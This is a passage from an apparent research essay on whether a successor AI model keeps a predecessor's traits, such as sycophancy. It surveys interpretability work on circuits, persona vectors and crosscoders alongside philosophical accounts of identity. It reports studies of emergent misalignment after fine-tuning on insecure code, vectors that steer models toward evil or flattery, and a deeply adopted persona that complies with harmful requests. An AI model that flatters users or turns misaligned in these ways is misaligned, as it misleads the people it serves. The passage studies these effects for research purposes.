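Random sets of the same number of heads scored at most 1%. The heads whose functions the researchers could identify had the same functions in all four models. The two arithmetic models used more heads, about 175 in all, including most of the original circuit. When the researchers copied the outputs of the object-fetching heads from either of these models into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to match. So fine-tuning had preserved the components and the algorithm, and had improved one step.

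Llama-7B could already do this task fairly well, which may be why fine-tuning left the circuit in place. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose mathematical tasks that their models did badly at first. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who found the toxic persona feature.) They treated a circuit as a network of components (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). During fine-tuning, the edges changed two to three times as fast as the nodes, so a list of the heads involved would have made the circuit look more stable than it was. Organisation is part of what makes something a mechanism, so the same parts connected differently may well be a different mechanism.

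Both studies concern narrow tasks with right answers, not character traits. The closest evidence about traits comes from emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned one small model on three kinds of harmful advice and found that any two of the resulting versions shared seven of their ten most important attention heads. That is a Jaccard similarity (shared items divided by distinct items across both lists) of 7/13, or about 0.54. Across all 368 heads they ranked, the correlation between versions ranged from 0.46 to 0.60.

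But the original model contains the same heads and doesn't have the trait. The two models differ in the information those heads carry. So two models can have the same components without sharing a trait, even if we classify traits by mechanism.

Directions don't always survive fine-tuning either. One did transfer in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, where a persona vector from a related fine-tuned version supplied a direction that the standard method had failed to extract. But removing the insecure-code direction from Li and colleagues' medical-advice model raised the share of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 15.28%, even though the insecure-code and medical-advice versions had the same base model.

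### From a base model to an assistant

A base model's components can change function even before assistant training begins. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the Pythia models, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints, through 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

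The models' algorithm for this has roughly three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others turn attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name or lowers the probability of the repeated one. In the 160-million-parameter model, one of the copying heads began copying after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model could still do the task.

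To check whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues disabled the connections behind each step and measured how much of the model's performance depended on them. The scores stayed fairly stable and were generally above 50%. This is a clear case of different components carrying out the same algorithm. A mechanist who identified a trait with particular heads would have to say that a model can lose the trait and gain another while doing what it did before. It seems better to identify the trait with the algorithm than with the heads, if with either. But Tigges and colleagues studied simple language tasks and did not follow the models through assistant training.

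*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* follows traits from pretraining to the finished assistant, though it compares directions instead of circuits. The researchers extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, then added them to the finished assistant. A grader model scored how strongly the replies showed each trait with and without the vector. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of the base model's training. Vectors from early checkpoints could already steer the assistant, though later ones generally had larger effects.

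The early vectors' cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of base training started at about 0.3. Adding such an early vector, scaled to length 1, moves the activation about 0.3 along the later vector's direction and about 0.95 at right angles to it. The early vector might therefore steer the assistant through the small part it shares with the later one, while the rest has some other effect or none.

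The content of the traits also changed as base training went on. The "evil" replies used to extract the vectors became more sadistic, and the sycophantic ones relied less on avoiding the problem in a user's view. So even a behavioural account might distinguish the early trait from the later one.

The vectors for evil and sycophancy lost much of their effect during the stage of assistant training in which the model learns to prefer better replies to worse ones. In a second model, Apertus-8B, evil vectors taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens hardly affected the assistant. A direction can therefore remain in a model that no longer readily shows the behaviour.

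Evidence about components is scarcer. In the main example, Chen and colleagues found that the opinion heads of Llama's base model overlap with those of its assistant. This suggests that assistant training strengthened an existing mechanism, as arithmetic training strengthened the one for tracking objects.

### Why two models' activations don't match up

Comparing separately trained models is harder because the numbers in their activations have no common meaning. Suppose one toy model has the sycophancy direction (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, but the second model might store everything the first does, rotated by 90 degrees, so that every activation (*x*, *y*) in the first corresponds to (−*y*, *x*) in the second. Rotating (1, 0) this way gives (0, 1), so the two directions would match exactly. Real models' activations often differ in their number of dimensions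 too, in which case cosine similarity isn't defined. Fine-tuned versions of one model largely avoid the problem because they start from the same weights.

Researchers therefore fit a map between the models. They run the same texts through both and look for a matrix *M* and an offset *b* such that

*h*₂ ≈ *M* *h*₁ + *b*

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the two models' activations for the same text. If δ is a steering direction in the first model, its counterpart in the second is *M*δ. The offset drops out because it is the same before and after steering:

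(*M*(*h*₁ + δ) + *b*) − (*M* *h*₁ + *b*) = *M*δ

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, base the case for such a map on the assumptions that two models with the same tokenizer and training data learn the same underlying features, that each stores a compressed version of them, and that a text activates them to the same degree in both. The researcher also has to pick corresponding layers. If a successor has a new tokenizer, different data or more layers, these assumptions may hold only roughly.

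How much a good fit shows also depends on the type of map. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so a good fit means that the models arrange their activations in nearly the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports approximate agreement of this kind, even between language and vision models. A good fit with a general matrix is weaker evidence of similarity because the matrix can also stretch and flatten the space.

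A map between two models' activations may fit ordinary text but fit poorly on the texts being studied. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on neutral sentences. The maps accounted for 48% to 70% of the variation in the target model's activations on new neutral sentences, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment that they wanted to study.

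### What carries over to a new model

Sadeghi and Becker used directions both to detect a concept and to steer the model with it. Despite the imperfect fit, the transferred directions kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance detection accuracy of the target model's own directions, but only 44% to 93% of their steering effect. Detection transferred better than steering in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. "Truthfulness" here meant whether a given answer was true, and "sentiment" whether a review was positive, so neither was a trait of the model.

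Within a single family of models, a direction can transfer across large differences in size even when much else in the models' activations does not. Bello and colleagues used vectors from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to steer a 9-billion-parameter one, for instance to talk about dogs. *VERS* (2026) found that a direction for reducing expressed doubt, taken from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, also worked in versions with up to 235 billion parameters. Translating the larger models' whole activations worked much less well. When the researchers used a tool built for the small model to describe these activations in words and then rebuilt them from the descriptions, they recovered only 33% to 39% of the variation, compared with 63% in the small model itself.

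Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested character traits directly. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder for two models at once, and each shared feature it learns has one direction in the first model and another in the second. They trained one on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then used it to translate Llama's persona vectors for sycophancy, evil and hallucination into vectors for Qwen. For each persona vector, they found the closest shared features and averaged those features' directions in Qwen, giving more weight to the closer ones. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter users much as the original had made Llama flatter them.

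Their crosscoder also reserved some features for each model alone, including one for Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Steering with these features changed the models' replies accordingly. A successor might likewise lack a feature behind one of its predecessor's traits. But when Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the method on artificial data with known features, it labelled some shared features as exclusive, so a feature labelled exclusive to one model may also exist in the other.

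A successful transfer can also be misleading. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code and counted how many of their replies to 115 non-coding prompts contained code. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction reduced the count by 21 to 51. In three of the four models, random directions of the same size had almost no effect. Directions mapped from another model reduced the count by 13 to 46 in half of the 12 pairings, but random or perpendicular directions did about as well in those pairings. The target models may have been easy to disturb. Syed points out that the sycophancy transfer from Llama to Qwen had no such controls, so it needs repeating with them. Stray code is a narrow measure, and the result might not hold for traits such as sycophancy.

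Other results suggest that transferred directions are partly shared and partly specific to a model. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that emotion vectors mapped from one model steered another towards the right emotions, even though their cosine similarity with the second model's own vectors was only 0.18 to 0.29. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) examined ten animal preferences and emotions, and found that adding a direction made a model better at predicting text that expressed the preference or emotion, but most reliably when the text came from the model that had supplied the direction.

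Even a successful, well-controlled transfer wouldn't show that two models share a mechanism. Adding a translated sycophancy vector to models A and B might strengthen the bias on retrieval in A but the suppression of the right answer in B. Both models would defer to users more often, so the transfer would count as a success. A failed transfer wouldn't show that the mechanisms differ either, because the map used to translate the vector may be wrong.

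### Comparing algorithms without a map

Researchers can avoid the map by comparing relations within each model. For example, they can compare the angle between two directions in one model with the corresponding angle in another, whatever coordinates each uses. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the angles between the directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise followed the same pattern in models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families. They extracted the directions afresh in each model, so the result doesn't show that a direction from one model would work in another. The pattern does concern character traits, but different circuits could produce similar angles.

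Tigges and colleagues compared algorithms in a similar way. Their Pythia models ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so a particular head in one had no counterpart in another. They therefore checked whether each model had heads that did the same jobs in the same order. For the sentence about John and Mary, the models mostly did, although the smallest lacked one type of head for detecting repeated names. All the models had the same training data and a similar design, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

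The same approach could work for a trait. The test that distinguishes A from B involves copying in the answer a model retrieves when the user states no opinion. It could also compare A with its successor, because researchers would run it separately inside each model. If it restores the right answer in both, they share at least the step at which the user's opinion biases retrieval. If it works only in A, the successor defers to the user through a different mechanism, even if A's sycophancy vector steers it well.

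## Rival accounts of what makes a model's character the same

A developer who replaces model A may want to know whether the new model has A's character. Several recent accounts are relevant, although most address other questions, such as which parts of an AI system make up one mind, or when an updated product is still the same product. The accounts differ most on whether a successor has A's character if it behaves as A did but works differently inside.

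### One persona in one model

Beckmann and Butlin use the term "model-persona view" for the view that a mind is the set of mechanisms in a particular model that contribute to its behaviour while a given persona is active. The helpful assistant would then be one mind, present at the same time on every server that runs the model.

Their best argument for the model-persona view is an example. The philosopher David Chalmers receives emails from people who believe that their long conversations with a chatbot have brought out a conscious being, which he calls Aura. Suppose a user grows attached to Aura, loses the account, and prompts the same model to produce the persona again in a new conversation. It seems natural to say that the user has, to some extent, recovered Aura. The view explains why, since the machinery that produced Aura was in the model all along.

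The main objection is that nothing psychological connects the two conversations, whereas there is a connection within a single conversation. In a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin edited the stored activations from the model's earlier replies as Aura, then asked ten times who it was. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a language model. Separate conversations have no such link, so two Auras could hold contradictory beliefs because their users had told them different things. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a mind might have branches whose beliefs differ, just as one person's beliefs differ over time. They present the view as one of three serious candidates, and it depends on persona regions, for which there is still little evidence.

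The objection matters less if the view is about traits, since two strangers can both be patient without any connection between them. But the view would need changing, because it ties a mind to a particular model. If traits worked that way, no other model could have A's trait, even with an exactly similar circuit. A mechanist would instead have to say that models share a trait when their mechanisms are of the same type, and then decide how closely mechanisms must match to count as the same type. Since personas probably reuse the same circuits, the mechanism would also have to include whatever selects the persona. Otherwise the same components might count as sycophancy in one persona and honesty in another.

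### A pattern in the conversation

Some services switch models in the middle of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think one mind then replaces another, because the new model has to process the transcript with its own weights and may form different plans. In their example, Claude is writing the second line of a couplet and has already chosen "rabbit" as the rhyme. A model that took over after two words might choose "habit" instead.

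Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, hold that a character can survive a switch between models because they locate it in the exchange between user and model, where each predicts the other, rather than inside the model. Following Daniel Dennett, they treat a pattern as real if it lets us describe the data more efficiently than by listing every detail. On this view, if people can predict a conversation efficiently only by attributing beliefs and desires to the character, the character really has them, however many models take turns producing it.

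Keeling and Street's comparison of chatbots with role-playing games suggests an objection. When two friends play a queen and a bard in Dungeons & Dragons, attributing beliefs to the queen helps to predict the game. But Keeling and Street deny that she has a mind, because the players' minds explain the game more simply. A critic could likewise say that a chatbot's model, if it has a mind, is only playing the character. Keeling and Street reject that explanation for chatbots, but it is hard to rule out without knowing more about what happens inside the model.

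This dispute can stay open because a trait doesn't need a mind of its own. "Sycophantic" only has to efficiently describe how a model's replies vary with what users tell it, and it could describe A and B equally well. The account also fits traits badly because a character of this kind exists only in a conversation, whereas a model has its dispositions even when nobody is talking to it.

### Recognising a character

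Regular users of Claude sometimes read an unfamiliar reply and think that it is "so Claude". Loi builds two inferences on this experience.

The first inference is from recognition to character. If these judgments come in degrees, extend to many kinds of task, work on new replies and hold up when people don't know where a reply came from, the best explanation may be that the replies share a real organisation of dispositions. Another model could have the same organisation, and so the same character.

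The second inference goes from character to cause. If one character appears in editing, argument and personal advice, a compact pattern of activations may coordinate it. Loi considers this more speculative and presents neither conclusion as established. His proposed experiment would test both:

1. Take replies from a specified version of Claude and remove the branding and familiar phrases.
2. Ask people who don't know the source to rate how Claude-like each reply is, and check that the ratings carry over to new raters, prompts and tasks.
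3. Find out whether a pattern of activations predicts the ratings of new replies better than simpler clues do, such as vocabulary, length or a request to imitate Claude.
4. Strengthen and weaken the pattern, and see whether the ratings rise and fall on unfamiliar tasks.

Steering would have to change what the model treats as important and how it handles disagreement, not just add a stock phrase such as "load-bearing". Outsiders could carry out the rating study, but Loi knows of no public way to read or change Claude's activations.

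If raters found a consistent character but researchers found no compact pattern behind it, the character could still be real. It might depend on many scattered mechanisms, on the prompt and the user as well as the model, or on different mechanisms in different versions of Claude. The failed search would show only that the character has no simple internal cause. The case for a real character would be weaker if researchers could steer a model to sound like Claude but raters found no consistent character in its ordinary replies, because the steering direction might control only a few surface habits.

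The strongest objection is that people are recognising a brand stereotype. Loi accepts that this may explain most "so Claude" judgments, and his controls are meant to test whether it explains all of them. Recognition also seems better suited to a general manner than to a trait like sycophancy. A reply that repeats a user's mistake can look just like an honest error, and a flattered user may be the least likely to notice the flattery. To identify sycophancy, raters would have to see how the model answers the same question when the user holds a different opinion.

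### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers can't reliably match internal states to psychological categories without studying behaviour in many contexts. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief is supposed to respond to evidence. A direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones could reflect either state, so researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence and watch what the model does to tell which it is.

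Such findings can also be fragile. Friedman and Duede cite classifiers that seemed to detect truth in a model's activations but failed on negated sentences. Later work overcame many of these problems.

They support their case with an argument about neuroscience that John Krakauer and colleagues made in 2017, using the example that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. A more detailed example is weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by producing an electric field, and adjust the field when another fish's interferes with it. Researchers had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. When they watched fish hunting, they realised that such signals mostly come from other fish, whereas signals from prey affect a much smaller area of the body. Experiments with these localised signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the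 researchers would otherwise have missed.

This is a strong argument about the order of research, and many mechanists already agree that researchers must pick out a phenomenon before looking for its mechanism. But it doesn't show that behaviour is what makes two traits the same. The work on electric fish ended with a mechanism, and a mechanist could use it to classify the fish's responses.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that detecting an internal representation with interpretability methods is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state.

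To show that a speaker can follow the rules of grammar without using them as she talks, Cappelen and Dever imagine one whose brain contains a module with those rules. When she talks, she relies instead on quick shortcuts, which the module checks and corrects when her brain is less busy. They say she is following the rules, although a scan taken while she spoke would reveal only the shortcuts. The corrections could even come from outside her head, from a linguist or other speakers.

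Cappelen and Dever argue that interpretability findings alone aren't sufficient to establish what a model represents. They describe researchers who generate the image that most strongly activates one part of a network, see a dog's snout in it, and conclude that the network detects snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers supplied the label. Something further has to make that part of the network represent snouts. Cappelen and Dever allow that interpretability findings, together with more philosophical argument, might support conclusions about what a model thinks.

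Their argument is weaker against the mechanistic answer than against claims about thought, because silencing A's early heads makes A give way less often however one interprets what the heads represent. The grammar example also still relies on a mechanism, but the important one is the process that trained the speaker, not what happens at the moment of speech. Someone might similarly classify A's trait by its training instead of its circuit.

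Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, raises the opposite worry, that the same output can come from different internal organisations, so a model that gives approved answers may lack a stable character. Zare wants evidence that the model's dispositions persist when inputs and incentives change. This counts against narrow testing more than against behavioural evidence in general. Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the capability being tested. They also concede that a result in one context may not hold in another.

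### Trustworthiness instead of parts

Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes a criterion for AI systems considered as artefacts. Two systems *x* and *y* are the same at time *t* if and only if they match in three ways:

- Function: their designers built them to do the same job.
- Trustworthiness profile: they have the same commitments to keep, such as accuracy above 90%.
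- Trustworthiness level: they keep those commitments equally well, so that τ*ₓ*(*t*) = τ*ᵧ*(*t*).

In a toy example, τ is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 if it is below 70%, so systems with accuracies of 91% and 97% are at the same level. Two parcel-sorting robots can therefore be the same sorting robot even though they run different neural networks. Two copies of a tool for detecting bone fractures stop being the same if one hospital maintains its copy badly.

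The best argument for this criterion is that AI systems need regular retraining, and a rule that required the same physical parts would count almost every update as a new system. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, applies the criterion to the EU's AI Act, which requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. In one case, a company retrains a hospital triage system and adds fairness constraints. The system's accuracy stays stable but its commitments change, so under the criterion it is no longer the same system unless the original documentation provided for the changes.

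A system that falls below its level and then recovers seems to go out of existence and come back. Ferrario denies this. He compares the system to a disassembled and reassembled watch, which he counts as a different watch made of the same parts, though many people would call it the same watch. The problem doesn't arise for traits, since a model can stop being honest and later become honest again.

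A more serious problem for traits is that the trustworthiness level combines several measurements. The sorting robots may differ in accuracy and safety and still match overall, just as two models may have the same sycophancy score when one gives way to opinions and the other to doubt. Ferrario also leaves out how an artefact's parts work together, which could have distinguished A from B. Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas included this in the criterion he adapted, so they count an aeroplane and a rocket as different artefacts though both fly. Ferrario replaced it with trustworthiness because AI systems have no standard arrangement of parts.

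### Three successors to model A

Three imaginary successors bring out the differences between these accounts:

- The copy is a newly trained model that gives way whenever A would, through the same biased retrieval.
- The rebuild also gives way whenever A would, but it retrieves the right answer and suppresses it.
- The restrained model has A's weights and circuit. Its developer has added a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that tells it not to defer to users, and it rarely gives way.

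*Heirloom* (2026) describes something like the rebuild. When a phone's base model changes, the add-on that personalised the old model may stop working. The researchers recorded the old personalised model's predictions and trained a new add-on to reproduce them. On movie tagging, the new models matched the old ones' average accuracy across three generations of upgrade. But models with equal accuracy can still give different answers, and movie tagging isn't a character trait.

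The verdicts below show whether the successor has A's sycophancy under each account. Ferrario's criterion gives a verdict only if the system's commitments include a limit on how often it gives way.

| Account | Copy | Rebuild | Restrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-persona view, adapted to traits | Same trait | Different trait | Same trait, hidden by the prompt |
| Pattern in the conversation | Same | Same | Absent while the prompt applies |
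| Recognisable character | Same | Same | Weakly expressed, or lost if the change is deep enough |
| Behaviour across contexts | Same, as far as tests show | Same, as far as tests show | Depends on tests with and without the prompt |
| Trustworthiness | Same | Same | Different |

Cappelen and Dever offer no criterion for traits. But if their argument extends to traits, we can't conclude that the rebuild lacks A's trait because its circuit differs from A's, or that the restrained model has the trait because it shares A's circuit.

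Much of the disagreement about the restrained model disappears once we specify whether the trait belongs to the model or to the product, which is the model together with its prompt. The prompt may only mask the trait, in which case the model is still sycophantic but the product is not.

Research on AI agents suggests that the distinction matters in practice. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), agents reliably kept an assigned persona while system-level instructions anchored it. Without those instructions, the conversation so far could either sustain or undermine the persona. Many agent systems store an agent's identity outside the model, on the assumption that developers can then replace the model freely. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) tests this assumption by keeping the stored material fixed, swapping in a model from another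 family, and measuring whether the agent's behaviour persists.

The disagreement about the rebuild is harder to resolve, because everyone can agree on what it does, how it works and which system they mean.

### Letting mechanisms correct the definition

A mixed view might do better than any of these accounts. On this view, behaviour defines a trait, but researchers revise the definition when the mechanism predicts new behaviour better than past behaviour does.

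Testers who have compared only stated opinions have no reason to expect A and the rebuild to respond differently to doubt, but someone who knows how the rebuild works might have one. If a test confirms the difference, the testers should split the trait. If the rebuild matches A in every situation, the prediction will fail and the testers can keep treating the trait as one.

Beckmann and Butlin report findings that suggest how this could work with real models. An assistant that plays Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests, but a model that has taken on the persona more deeply does not. Other research they cite found that convincing historical roles left a model's internal representation of truth largely intact, while emergent misalignment changed it more broadly. Measuring such representations might reveal whether a model was only playing Voldemort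 or had taken on the persona more deeply, before anyone made a harmful request. Nobody seems to have shown that this would predict refusals better than asking the model a few well-chosen questions.

A fair comparison needs a behavioural record with more than one kind of question, because knowledge of a mechanism will easily beat a narrower record. Loi's experiment sets a better standard, because the activations have to outperform simpler clues on new replies.

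A mechanist could object that the mixed view is just the dispositional answer with better evidence. This is largely true, because the mixed view still splits a trait only where behaviour differs. Once researchers have measured that difference, Woodward's condition for an autonomous explanation may hold for ordinary use. The mechanism also helps researchers correct their definition of the trait without changing the trait, since the two models would have differed in their response to doubt before anyone thought of testing it.

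The view also needs a reason not to count responses to ablation or further training as new behaviour. If they counted, almost any difference in mechanism would mean a different trait. One possible reason is that retraining or ablation changes a model's dispositions, so what the model does afterwards is poor evidence of the dispositions it had before. Similarly, a soft clay pot is still soft even though firing would make it hard. A developer planning to retrain the rebuild would still need to know about its circuit, but could record it separately from the model's traits.
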